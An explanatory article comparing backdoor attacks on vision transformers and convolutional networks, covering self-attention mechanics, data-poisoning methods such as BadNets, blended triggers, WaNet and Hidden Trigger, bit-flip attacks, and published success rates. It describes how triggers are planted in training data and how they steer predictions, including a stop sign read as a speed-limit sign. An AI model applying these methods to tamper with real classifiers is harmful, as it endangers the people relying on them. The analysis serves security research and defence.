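# Backdoor attacks on vision transformers, and how attention makes them differ from attacks on convolutional networks

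## How vision transformers read images and what a backdoor is

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model. An image classifier with a backdoor labels ordinary pictures correctly, but when a picture contains a particular pattern or alteration, called the trigger, it outputs a class that an attacker chose in advance. Researchers demonstrated such attacks in 2017 on convolutional networks (CNNs), then the standard image models, which use small filters that each cover only a local area. The vision transformer (ViT), introduced in 2020, cuts a picture into square patches and relates them to one another through self-attention. It soon matched or beat CNNs on the usual benchmarks. Attackers can plant backdoors in both kinds of model, but the two process pictures differently, and this affects which triggers work, where in the picture an attacker should put them and how a defender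 might find them.

### From pixels to a prediction

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, which had become dominant in language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. For example, if the paper's base model, ViT-Base, reads a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in patches of 16 by 16, the patches form a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 in total. (For an image of height H and width W and patches of side P, the number is HW/P².) Each patch holds 256 pixels with three colour values each, which makes a list of 768 numbers.

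The model multiplies this list by a matrix learned in training, a step called linear embedding. In ViT-Base the result is again a vector of 768 numbers. This vector is the patch's token, and it represents the patch in every later layer, although each layer updates its values.

A token does not yet record where its patch lay in the photograph, so the model adds a position embedding, a learned vector for each place in the grid. Without these embeddings, a ViT treats the picture as an unordered set of patches, but it loses only a little accuracy. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured this in a quick test on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They gave a linear classifier five examples per class, and accuracy was 64.2% with position embeddings and 61.4% without them.

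The model adds a class token in front of the 196 patch tokens. This token doesn't correspond to any patch, and its starting value is the same for every image. The 197 tokens then pass through 12 layers. In each layer, self-attention mixes information between tokens, and then a small neural network processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token instead of overwriting it. After the 12th layer, a linear layer computes one score per class from the class token alone, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

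The class token initially contains no information about the image, and self-attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. A trigger in a corner patch can therefore change the prediction only if attention carries its effect into the class token, either directly or through other patches. Some transformers have no class token and instead average the patch tokens at the end. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging performs about as well with a suitable learning rate.

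### The self-attention formula

The operation itself comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who designed it for machine translation:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The model multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. Q, K and V are tables of these vectors, with one row per token. Kᵀ is K with rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ is a 197 by 197 table of scores. The score in row i and column j is the dot product of token i's query with token j's key, and it is high when the two vectors are long and point the same way.

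Here, d is the number of entries in a query or key, which is 64 in ViT-Base. If those entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and dividing by √d brings the variance back to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large unscaled scores would push the softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish, which slows learning.

After the scores are divided by √d, softmax works on one row at a time. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results in that row, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 1, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Multiplying these weights by V then gives each token a weighted average of the values of all tokens, including its own.

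The three learned matrices stay fixed after training, but the queries and keys are computed from the image, so the attention weights differ for each image. Each layer of ViT-Base runs 12 of these operations, called heads, in parallel and combines their outputs. Each head has its own matrices.

The class token's row contains one weight for each of the 196 patches. Arranged on the 14 by 14 grid, these weights form an attention map for one head in one layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues combined layers with attention rollout, which averages the weights over the heads and multiplies the resulting tables from layer to layer. On ordinary photographs, the bright areas fell on parts that matter for the classification. Rollout gives the same map for every class, so Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, used a variant that also multiplies the weights by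 the gradient of one class's score. Neither map proves that a bright patch caused the prediction.

### How a convolutional network differs

In a CNN, each unit takes its input from a small neighbourhood in the layer below, and the same filter slides over the whole image. A small square therefore activates the same filter wherever it sits, but its effect combines with information from the far side of the image only after several layers have widened the area each unit covers. Vaswani and colleagues calculate that linking any two of n positions takes roughly n/k layers with ordinary filters of width k, but only one layer of self-attention. Trained ViTs do use these long-range connections. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far apart the connected patches lie and found that, in the lowest layers, some heads attend to most of the image while others stay local.

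Because locality is not built into a ViT, the model must learn it, which takes more data. ViTs trained only on ImageNet were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets, a widely used family of CNNs, of similar size. They overtook ResNets after training on datasets of 14 to 300 million images. Even on the smaller of those datasets, training one of the larger ViTs took about 30 days on an eight-core cloud processor. Users therefore have a strong reason to download a trained ViT and adapt it to their own task (fine-tuning), which gives attackers an opportunity.

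Experiments on backdoors also use several relatives of the original ViT, and one model without any attention:

- DeiT stays close to the ViT's design but learns from ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures, where the original drew on up to 300 million.
- CaiT, from *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (2021), has more layers and brings in the class token only in the last few.
- LeViT places convolutions before its attention layers and shrinks the grid of tokens in stages, for speed.
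- Swin computes self-attention inside small windows that shift from layer to layer, and it has no class token, as Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*.
- ResMLP replaces self-attention with learned mixing weights that are the same for every picture.

A claim that transformers are easier to backdoor than CNNs therefore needs to specify which transformer. A trigger in a Swin model cannot affect every other patch in one step, and a trigger in ResMLP cannot change the mixing weights at all.

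### BadNets, the basic attack

The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The attacker pastes a small pattern on some of the training pictures and changes their labels to the target class. The model then trains normally on the mixture. Because the pattern predicts the target label very reliably, the model learns it as a strong feature of that class. Pictures without the pattern keep their correct labels, and the model learns from them as usual.

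Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits with a small CNN. The trigger was one or a few bright pixels in the bottom right corner. When they used the single pixel to make the network read one digit as another, the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered digits. Some filters in the first layer responded specifically to the trigger.

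A second experiment used American traffic signs, with a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a Post-it note. The model classified more than 90% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% before the attack and between 87.1% and 90.2% after it, depending on the trigger. With the bomb as trigger, though, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user who checked each class separately would probably have noticed.

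This is a dirty-label attack because it changes the labels. In a clean-label attack, every altered picture keeps its correct label, so a person who checks labels against pictures finds nothing wrong.

On a ViT, the position of a pasted square also determines how many patches it covers. A 16-by-16-pixel square at an arbitrary position can straddle four patches, so each of the four tokens contains only part of it. A patch-wise trigger fills exactly one patch, so a single token contains the whole pattern.

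### Three other standard attacks

The blended attack spreads the trigger over the entire picture. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) mixes each picture x with a fixed image k, such as a cartoon or random noise, to produce αk + (1 − α)x. A small α makes the pattern hard to see in the training data, and the attacker can use a larger α later when carrying out the attack.

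*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends each picture very slightly with one fixed, smooth distortion instead of adding a pattern. During training, the model also saw other distortions with correct labels, so that it would respond only to the chosen one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a CNN correctly classified 94.15% of clean pictures and misclassified 99.55% of warped ones as the attacker intended. Human inspectors misjudged 28.0% of the images, against at most 7.7% for the older attacks in the same test. *DeBackdoor* (2025) classifies this as a dynamic trigger, because the same warp changes each picture's pixels differently, and notes that it evades detectors that search for one common pattern.

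The Hidden Trigger attack is clean-label, and its trigger never appears in the training data. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) altered a picture of the target class almost invisibly, so that a network's internal features for it came close to those for a picture from another class with the trigger pasted on. A model that learns to put the altered picture in the target class then tends to put pictures with the trigger there too. In a two-class test, a trigger covering less than 2% of the picture reduced accuracy from 98% to 40%. The method relies on the victim keeping most of a pre-trained network unchanged, and Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) report in *Sleeper Agent* that it fails on networks trained from scratch.

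### What the attacker controls

Some attackers can only add pictures to the training data. Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the model or the other training pictures. They added 57 pictures of faces wearing a particular pair of purple sunglasses to a training set of about 600,000, and the model then identified more than 90% of test faces with those sunglasses as the target person. The Hidden Trigger attack also works through data alone, but the attacker needs a network to compare features. In the original experiments, this was the same pre-trained network that the victim later fine-tuned.

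In other attacks, such as WaNet, the attacker controls the whole training process. Gu and colleagues describe how this might happen when a user pays someone else to train a model and accepts it if it is accurate enough on a private set of clean pictures. This check cannot reveal a backdoor because none of the pictures contains the trigger.

An attacker may also change the finished weights. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their traffic-sign model on clean Swedish signs and found that the backdoor partly survived, with 74.9% accuracy on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. When they amplified the weights leading into the neurons that responded to the trigger before retraining, accuracy fell to 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on triggered ones. For ViTs, Karayalçin and colleagues cite the TrojViT attack, which activates the backdoor by flipping a limited number of bits in the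 stored weights.

### Measuring an attack

Most results can be described with three numbers: the poisoning rate, clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR). If an attacker alters 500 of the 50,000 pictures in a ten-class training set, the poisoning rate is 1%. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model classifies correctly. If an unattacked model classifies 9,500 of 10,000 test pictures correctly and the backdoored model 9,460, the attack lowers clean accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, from 95.0% to 94.6%. To measure the ASR, the tester leaves out the 1,000 test pictures that already belong to the target class and puts the trigger on the other 9,000. If the backdoored model assigns 8,550 of these to the target class, the ASR is 95%.

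Published poisoning rates and ASRs are not always calculated over the same set of pictures. Subramanya and colleagues applied the Hidden Trigger attack to ViT-Base by adding 600 altered pictures to ImageNet, a poisoning rate of 0.05%. But all 600 carried the target label, and an ImageNet class has about 1,300 pictures on average, so the altered ones made up nearly a third of that class. The ASR was 61.4%, and clean accuracy was 79.04%, compared with 79.09% for the unattacked model. That ASR is an average over ten pairs of source and target classes, with each pair tested only on pictures from its source class. Nguyen and Tran's ASR covers pictures from all classes.

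A low ASR may mean that an architecture resists the trigger, or only that the model saw too few poisoned examples to learn it. Among the ViTs that Karayalçin and colleagues examined in 2026, some with a poisoning rate of 1% reached an ASR of only about 40 to 70%. The researchers left models with an ASR below 90% out of their main averages.

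## How self-attention lets one patch outweigh the others

### From a corner patch to the class token

Suppose an attacker pastes a patch-wise trigger in the top left corner of a photograph given to ViT-Base. The trigger fills its input patch completely, so its token enters the first layer as the same 768 numbers whatever the rest of the photograph shows. The class token's starting value is also fixed, so the first-layer score between its query and the trigger's key is the same in every picture that contains the trigger. If a trigger straddles four patches, each of their tokens also depends on the surrounding pixels, so the keys vary between pictures.

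The softmax turns the score into a weight, and the class token receives the trigger's value vector in proportion to that weight. Every patch token whose query matches the trigger's key also takes in some of that vector, so after one layer all 197 tokens may carry a trace of it. From the second layer on, the class token can pick up the trigger from the trigger's token and from other tokens that carry a trace of it. A trace stays in a token unless a later layer cancels it.

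One key can match many queries at once because the queries in a head often resemble one another. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) describes how the queries form one cluster and the keys form another some distance away when the vectors entering an attention layer have an average far from zero, as they typically do in trained transformers. If a single key moves towards the query cluster, it can become the best match for most of the queries.

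The researchers tested how easily this happens with artificial tokens drawn from a normal distribution. They altered one token and measured how large the change had to be before 95% of the queries gave it at least 99% of their weight. A smaller change was enough when the query and key matrices had larger entries, the vectors were longer, or their average was further from zero. Training seems to make real models easier to disturb in this way. A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For the product of the query and key matrices in the first layer of ViT-Base, this value was 0.8 at random initialisation and about 61 after training. In the sixth layer of the trained model it was just under 5, so the early layers may be the easiest to disturb.

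### How the softmax turns scores into weights

If 196 other tokens have equal scores and the trigger's score is higher by s after division by √d, the trigger's weight is eˢ / (eˢ + 196). In ViT-Base, √d is 8, so s = 5 requires a dot product that is 40 higher.

| Trigger's lead in score | Weight on the trigger | Weight on each other token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51% | 0.51% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 0.49% |
| 5 | 43.1% | 0.29% |
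| 8 | 93.8% | 0.03% |

The weight w grows at a rate of w(1 − w) per unit of score. This rate is half a percentage point when all scores are equal, about 25 points when w is 43%, and about 6 points when w is 94%. A trigger therefore gains almost no weight from a small lead in score, but a moderate lead gives it a large share.

In a real picture, the other tokens' scores aren't equal. If another token, such as the one covering a dog's head, also leads by 5, the trigger's weight falls from 43% to 30%. A longer sequence also lowers the trigger's weight. A ViT that reads pictures of 384 by 384 pixels in 16-pixel patches has 577 tokens, so a lead of 5 gives a weight of about 20%. But raising the lead to 6.1 brings the weight back to 43%, so nearly tripling the number of tokens offers little protection.

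The weights in a row always add up to 1, so any weight the trigger gains comes from the other tokens. When the trigger's score leads by 8, the other 196 tokens share about 6% of the weight, and that head passes on very little information about the object in the photograph. This is only one of 12 heads, however, and a trigger that scores highly in one may score poorly in the rest.

### Why weight alone is not influence

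For the class token, the output of a head is w × (the trigger's value vector) + (1 − w) × (the weighted average of the other value vectors), where w is the attention weight on the trigger. Suppose one direction in this space counts towards the attacker's class. A trigger with 43% of the weight and a value of 0.1 in that direction contributes 0.043. A trigger with 5% of the weight and a value of 4 contributes 0.2, almost five times as much. An attention map shows only the weights, so it would rank these two triggers in the wrong order.

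A trigger whose value vector equals the average of the others changes nothing, even at a weight of 94%. If its value vector is close to zero, a high weight mostly removes information about the rest of the image. That can make the model wrong, but it doesn't make it choose a particular class. For a backdoor to work, the trigger's value vector must also contain information that later layers, or the final linear layer, can connect with the target class.

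Gradient descent affects the value vectors more easily than the attention weights. Lovisotto and colleagues compared the two routes by which a change in the input alters an attention layer's output, and found that the gradient through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. This is because a token's weight w changes with its score at the rate w(1 − w), which is close to zero when the token has almost none of the weight or almost all of it. The researchers note that the same imbalance could affect the later stages of ordinary training, but they left that question open. If it does, a model trained on poisoned images might learn the trigger mainly through its values, with little change in its attention weights.

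### The same trigger in a convolutional network

A trigger's influence spreads more slowly in a CNN. A 3 by 3 filter that moves one pixel at a time combines each position with its immediate neighbours. After one such convolution, a 16 by 16 trigger affects an area of 18 by 18 pixels, or about 0.6% of a 224 by 224 pixel image. Each further layer adds two pixels to the width, so even a trigger in the centre would need 104 layers to reach all the edges. Real CNNs need far fewer because they shrink the grid between layers, but they still need many more than one.

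The filters also stay the same for every picture, so a CNN has no counterpart to the softmax, which takes weight away from other patches when one patch scores highly. A trigger can still dominate if its activation is large enough. ResNet-50 averages its final activations over a 7 by 7 grid of positions. If 48 positions have an activation of 1 and the trigger raises the remaining one to 100, that position supplies 68% of the total. *PatchGuard* (2020) defends CNNs against this by using networks whose units each depend on only a small part of the picture, so a malicious square can corrupt only a few of them. Those few would need unusually large activations to dominate the average, and PatchGuard masks such activations.

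The difference between the two architectures is therefore one of degree. In both, a large activation can let a trigger affect the prediction. Self-attention can also raise the trigger's share of the attention weight, which lowers the share left for everything else.

### Evidence from adversarial patches

The earliest measurements of this effect come from adversarial patches, which attack a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker computes how the finished model's output depends on each pixel in a small square, then adjusts those pixels until the model makes a mistake. In a backdoor attack, the attacker interferes with the training data or the weights, and the trigger can be an arbitrary pattern. Subramanya and colleagues used randomly generated squares, which had an ASR of 0% on clean models and worked only after the poisoning. An adversarial patch works because its pixels were adjusted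 to fool the model, and Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, found that such a patch hardly ever worked on another picture or another model.

Gu, Tresp and Qin also compared vision transformers with CNNs. They had noticed that training choices such as the type of normalisation can change a model's robustness considerably, so they trained ResNets with the same settings as DeiT models of similar size. They then measured the fooling rate, the share of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after the attack. When one adversarial patch filled one input patch, the fooling rate was 61.5% for DeiT-small and 30.6% for ResNet-50. When they placed the adversarial patch at random, so that it could straddle several input patches, the rate for DeiT-small fell to 47.9%.

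Natural corruptions had the opposite effect. When the researchers applied noise, blur and other corruptions of this kind to 96 of the 196 patches, DeiT-small misclassified 7.4% of the pictures, compared with 18.2% for ResNet-50. The attention maps gave the corrupted patches less weight than the rest. So a patch doesn't receive more attention just because it looks odd. Its key has to match the queries, and the key of a randomly damaged patch usually doesn't.

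The maps of DeiT under attack showed attention moving to the adversarial patch, though other measurements suggest a more modest shift. Gu, Tresp and Qin computed how strongly the score of the correct class depended on each pixel. The adversarial patch covered 0.5% of the picture and accounted for 2.0% of the total sensitivity in DeiT-small and 0.4% in ResNet-50. In DeiT-small, that is about four times the patch's share of the area, but most of the sensitivity was to pixels outside it.

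For each picture, *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) selected the input patch that received the most attention weight in the fifth layer and let that patch's pixels take any values. Accuracy under attack was 6.3% for DeiT-S and 24.0% for ResNet-50. The larger models were nearly equal, at 22.1% for DeiT-B and 22.6% for ResNet-152. Also optimising the pixels to attract attention lowered DeiT-B's accuracy to 19.0%.

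When Fu and colleagues restricted the attack, DeiT-S became more accurate than ResNet-50. With changes limited to 0.05% of the picture's pixels, all inside one patch, DeiT-S kept an accuracy of 69.0% and ResNet-50 kept 57.0%. When each pixel could change by at most 8 steps out of 255, DeiT-S kept 66.8% and ResNet-50 kept 51.2%. The transformer was the weaker model only when the attack strongly changed most of a patch. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2023) saw a related pattern with backdoors in *You Are Catching My Attention*, where attention rose on a trigger that exactly filled one input patch, but not on misaligned or blended triggers.

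Neither attack described so far separates the effect of the attention weights from that of the values. Lovisotto and colleagues came closer by adding an objective that directly raises the scores between the queries and the adversarial patch's key. It acts on the scores before the softmax, which flattens the gradient. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images with a 16 by 16 square in the top left corner. ViT-Base classified 85.0% of the clean images correctly and 13.5% of those with a conventionally optimised patch. When the objective also raised the score for the class token's query, accuracy fell to 2.6%.

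With a stronger optimiser, the conventional attack reduced accuracy to 3.1% and the attack on the scores reduced it to 0.1%. ResNet-50 still reached 49.0% under the conventional attack. The 384 by 384 pixel version of ViT-Base had 577 tokens, and the patch covered only 0.17% of the picture, but the attack on the scores still reduced accuracy to 1.9%. On DeiT-B, the attack on the scores made less difference, lowering accuracy from 16.8% to 13.1%. The comparison with ResNet-50 also depends on the patch being in the corner. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that a patch in the centre might do more damage to a CNN.

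In one experiment, researchers optimised a patch only to attract attention in the first transformer layer of DETR, an object detector that puts a transformer on top of a CNN, rather than to change the output. The standard detection score fell from 54.4 to 2.1 in one version of DETR, but only from 53.0 to 29.5 in another. Misdirected attention can therefore be enough to make a detector miss most objects, which requires only a loss of information. A backdoor, however, has to produce a particular answer.

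If concentrated weight causes the vulnerability, spreading the weight should reduce it. Gu, Tresp and Qin divided the scores by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax. Setting T = 2 halves a lead of 8 to 4, which lowers the weight in the worked example from 94% to 22%. Dividing the scores this way made DeiT more robust to adversarial patches and rarely reduced its clean accuracy. Swin, which uses windowed attention, was about as robust as the CNNs. So was MLP-Mixer, a model that cuts pictures into patches but has no attention, with a fooling rate of 31.4%. Cutting pictures into patches therefore does not by itself explain the result for DeiT. These findings all concern adversarial patches, and a backdoor trigger without optimised pixels might not depend on attention as much.

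### Replacing self-attention in a backdoored ViT

In *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of self-attention by replacing the self-attention layers in ViT-Small with the mixing layers of ResMLP. They kept the rest of the design, including the class token and position embeddings, and trained both versions from scratch on ImageNet.

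In the original *ResMLP* model (Touvron, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2021), a mixing layer multiplies the patch tokens by a 196 by 196 table of learned weights. The weight one patch gives another depends only on their positions in the grid, not on their contents. In the early layers, the learned weights look much like small convolution filters, with most of the weight on nearby patches. A trigger can still have a large effect on such a network through the numbers in its token.

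Subramanya and colleagues attacked both versions with BadNets, the Hidden Trigger attack and WaNet:

| | ViT-Small with self-attention | ViT-Small with fixed mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, unattacked model | 78.2% | 72.7% |
| ASR, BadNets | 69.0% | 54.4% |
| ASR, Hidden Trigger | 56.2% | 37.4% |
| ASR, WaNet | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| Mean ASR | 50.9% | 37.4% |

The attacks changed clean accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points in both versions. The researchers suggest that the few tokens containing the trigger cannot easily dominate the features when the weights are fixed. Attention can give some tokens much more impact than others.

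After the initial training on clean pictures, Subramanya and colleagues added the poisoned pictures and trained only the final linear layer, keeping the rest of the network frozen. The attention layers therefore could not learn the trigger. The experiment compares only how strongly an unfamiliar trigger affects the features at the end of the network, and how easily a linear layer can connect that effect with the target class. An attack that retrains the whole network could widen or close the gap between the two versions.

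The version with fixed mixing was also the weaker classifier by 5.5 percentage points, which may account for part of the fall in ASR. A network that extracts less useful features from pictures may also preserve less of the trigger, however it moves information between tokens. The WaNet result is consistent with this. WaNet warps the entire picture, so there is no small group of trigger tokens for attention to single out. Its ASR still fell by about a quarter of its original value, compared with about a fifth for BadNets and a third for the Hidden Trigger attack. If the loss of attention mattered only because a few tokens could no longer dominate, WaNet's ASR should have fallen less than the other two. However, the WaNet difference is only 7 points, and each figure rests on only 500 pictures, from ten pairs of classes with 50 validation pictures per class.

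However, low accuracy doesn't generally go with a low ASR. In the same paper's comparison of architectures, VGG16 and ResNet-18 were both less accurate on clean pictures than the altered ViT-Small, but had higher mean ASRs, at 43.6% and 41.3%. This evidence is only indirect, because both are CNNs and differ from the altered ViT in many other ways, but it makes it harder to attribute the entire fall in ASR to a weaker model.

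A better control would compare models with equal clean accuracy. One option is to train a normal ViT-Small only until it also reaches about 72.7%, and then attack it in the same way. Another is to use a stronger model without attention, such as the 24-layer ResMLP that Touvron and colleagues trained. It reached 79.4% on ImageNet, close to the 79.8% of DeiT-S, although it needed about 30% more computation per picture. Without such a control, the 13.5-point fall in mean ASR is best read as the combined effect of removing attention and weakening the model. Almost three quarters of the original ASR remained after the replacement, so most of these attacks' success does not depend on self-attention.

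## Attack success with ordinary triggers in transformers and convolutional networks

An attacker doesn't have to design a trigger around attention. Several groups have attacked ViTs with the white squares, blended images and warps that researchers developed for attacks on CNNs. The results seem to conflict. Small squares usually succeed slightly more often on ViTs than on CNNs, a faint blended image mostly failed on ViTs, and two papers claim that attacks made for CNNs generally work poorly on ViTs. The experiments also differed greatly in size and method. They used between 600 and well over 100,000 poisoned pictures, and retrained anything from one layer to the whole network.

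### White squares and blended images

Yuan and colleagues took published DeiT and ResNet models that had already learned ImageNet. They fine-tuned them on ImageNet for one epoch (a single pass through the data) with a poisoning rate of 10%, which means nearly 130,000 altered pictures. One trigger was a white square near the top left corner. The other was a picture of Hello Kitty, blended in at α = 0.02 or 0.04 during training and at 0.2 during the test. The table gives the ASRs, with DeiT-T and DeiT-S as the tiny and small versions of DeiT:

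| Trigger | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-T | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-pixel square, filling one patch | 91.5% | 94.1% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| 24-pixel square, same corner | 92.7% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 96.6% |
| 32-pixel square, same corner | 93.5% | 95.7% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| 16-pixel square, straddling four patches | 92.4% | 94.6% | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Blended image, α = 0.02 in training | 94.8% | 94.7% | 21.2% | 21.6% |
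| Blended image, α = 0.04 in training | 99.2% | 99.9% | 91.5% | 94.8% |

With the square that filled one patch, the attack success rate was 2.2 percentage points higher on DeiT-S than on ResNet-50. DeiT-S also lost less clean accuracy, 0.6 points compared with 3.0 for ResNet-50.

The straddling square started eight pixels further down and to the right, so each of four tokens combined 64 white pixels with 192 pixels of the photograph, and the white pixels were in a different corner of each patch. The model had to learn four different, weaker signals instead of one token that was identical in every poisoned picture.

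This shift lowered the ASR by 5.2 points on DeiT-T and 2.3 points on DeiT-S, but raised it by less than a point on the two ResNets. The ASR was then slightly higher on ResNet-50 than on DeiT-S. DeiT-T's clean accuracy fell from 72.0% before any attack to 70.8% with the aligned square and 67.6% with the straddling one. Still, the straddling square worked on more than 90% of pictures in every model, so a trigger doesn't have to match the patch grid. Yuan and colleagues give one figure per setting and no measure of variation between training runs, so differences of a point or two may not be reliable.

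The blended image produced a much larger gap. At α = 0.02, no pixel changes by more than about 5 steps out of 255, and the DeiT models hardly learned the trigger, even though it was ten times stronger in the test. Doubling its strength in training raised the ASR on DeiT-S from 21.6% to 94.8%. The DeiT models may therefore miss this trigger only when it is below a certain strength, at least within one epoch, rather than resist blended images in general.

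At α = 0.02, where the ResNets had a high ASR, clean accuracy fell by 10.4 points in ResNet-18 and 7.0 points in ResNet-50, but by less than a point in both DeiT models. The ResNets may have lost more because they could not reliably tell a faintly blended picture from a clean one. A tenth of the training pictures carried the target label because of the attack, so a model that confuses blended and clean pictures would also assign some clean ones to the target class. A user who tested the ResNets on clean pictures would probably notice such a loss. At α = 0.04, the ResNets lost about 3 points of clean accuracy and the DeiT models less than half a point.

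### Seven architectures with a frozen network

Subramanya and colleagues tested a much weaker attack, adding only 600 poisoned images (0.05% of ImageNet) and training only the last layer. They tested seven architectures, including PatchConv, a convolutional network that combines its final features through attention instead of averaging them.

| Model | Where it uses attention | BadNets | Hidden Trigger | WaNet | Mean ASR |
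|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT | Every layer | 68.7% | 81.6% | 29.3% | 59.9% |
| ViT-Base | Every layer | 69.6% | 61.4% | 41.8% | 57.6% |
| VGG16 | Nowhere | 63.0% | 55.0% | 12.8% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Nowhere | 56.2% | 41.8% | 26.0% | 41.3% |
| PatchConv | Final step only | 46.2% | 38.4% | 35.4% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Nowhere | 52.4% | 34.8% | 32.2% | 39.8% |
| ResMLP | Nowhere | 27.0% | 23.2% | 27.8% | 26.0% |

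The paper's abstract calls ViT the least robust architecture, but CaiT has the higher mean ASR, and the main text describes CaiT as slightly less robust than ViT. Their order is not very informative, because the two means are only 2.3 points apart and, with 500 pictures per attack, chance alone could move an ASR by about four points in either direction. The gap of 14 points or more between these two models and the three ordinary CNNs is much harder to attribute to chance.

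But that gap depends on the attack. With BadNets, the attack success rate (ASR) for ViT-Base is only 6.6 points higher than for VGG16. With WaNet, CaiT has a lower ASR than ResNet-50 and PatchConv. ResMLP has the lowest ASR for BadNets and the Hidden Trigger attack, but with WaNet its ASR is slightly higher than ResNet-18's and far higher than VGG16's.

Subramanya and colleagues note that the architectures were trained differently, including in their augmentation (random changes to the training pictures, such as cropping), so they consider comparisons among the transformer-style models, which share more of their training recipe, especially useful. CaiT and PatchConv make a good pair because their clean accuracy is almost equal, at 82.3% and 82.1%. CaiT's ASR was 22 points higher than PatchConv's with BadNets and 43 points higher with the Hidden Trigger attack, but 6 points lower with WaNet.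 This pattern would make sense if attention throughout the network mainly helps small triggers. But PatchConv also uses convolutions, so the pair does not isolate the effect of attention. The same paper's experiment with ViT-Small, which replaced only the attention layers, comes closer.

Subramanya and colleagues suggest that the transformer may preserve simple features, such as edges and colours, into its last layers, which would be another reason for the high ASR on ViTs. Information about a small square trigger would then still reach the last layer, the only one trained on the poisoned pictures. This could happen even if the trigger never received much attention weight, because a ViT's layers add to the tokens without overwriting them.

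After the WaNet attack, clean accuracy was 3.0 points higher than before for ResMLP and 1.7 points higher for ViT-Base. The 600 poisoned pictures are unlikely to have improved the models this much, so the clean and poisoned versions may have differed in some other way. This makes small differences in the table harder to interpret.

### BackdoorBench and a trigger that failed

In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a common test for backdoor attacks and defences. They ran 12 attacks on ViT-B/16 (ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches) and three CNNs, using four datasets and poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. They also published the backdoored models.

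Karayalçin and colleagues downloaded many of the ViT models for their 2026 study, with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The 33 models with an attack success rate of at least 90% averaged 97.7%. They included models attacked with WaNet and with SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each picture. The average excludes models below 90%. On CIFAR-10, six attacks at three poisoning rates should make 18 models, but only 12 reached 90%.

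The low-frequency attack, which adds an optimised pattern that changes only gradually across the picture, failed on every available ViT. Karayalçin and colleagues left it out because its ASR was always below 5%, but Wu and colleagues list it among the triggers that generalise well on a ResNet. WaNet also changes the whole picture and worked on some of the same ViTs, so the trigger's coverage alone can't explain the failure. A very smooth pattern slightly shifts the shade of most 16-pixel patches, much as different lighting would. A ViT trained on millions of photographs may have learned to ignore such changes, but this is a guess.

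Wu and colleagues also compared architectures directly, but only the three CNNs (VGG19, the ResNet and the more recent ConvNeXt). VGG19 generally had a lower ASR than the other two with WaNet, SSBA and BppAttack, which slightly reduces the number of colours in a picture. To find out why, they gave each model equal numbers of clean and triggered pictures and recorded which ones activated each neuron most strongly. Some neurons in the ResNet and ConvNeXt responded mainly to triggered pictures. In VGG19, this response was sometimes weak even in the last layers.

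The ResNet and ConvNeXt have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, but VGG19 does not. The researchers suspect that these connections amplify the trigger's effect. ViTs also have them, so they may explain part of the difference in the experiment by Subramanya and colleagues, where WaNet had an ASR of 41.8% on ViT-Base and 12.8% on VGG16. ResNet-50, where the ASR was 32.2%, is a fairer comparison with ViT-Base.

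### Do attacks made for CNNs fail on ViTs?

The main comparison in *TrojViT* (Zheng, Lou and Jiang, 2022) uses DeiT-small on ImageNet and includes TBT and ProFlip, two attacks that plant a backdoor in a CNN by flipping bits in its stored weights. The ASR was 94.7% with TBT and 95.9% with ProFlip, while clean accuracy fell from 79.5% to 69.0% and 70.5% respectively. These high ASRs contradict part of the paper's claim that CNN attacks transferred to ViTs without adaptation give both low clean accuracy and a low ASR.

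These attacks work under unusual constraints. TBT changed 384 of the model's 22 million weights and ProFlip changed 320, and neither attack retrains the model on its original training data. When an attacker poisons the training set, the model still trains on hundreds of thousands of correctly labelled pictures, which help preserve its clean accuracy. The loss of about ten points is therefore weak evidence of how much clean accuracy a model would lose to a poisoning attack such as BadNets.

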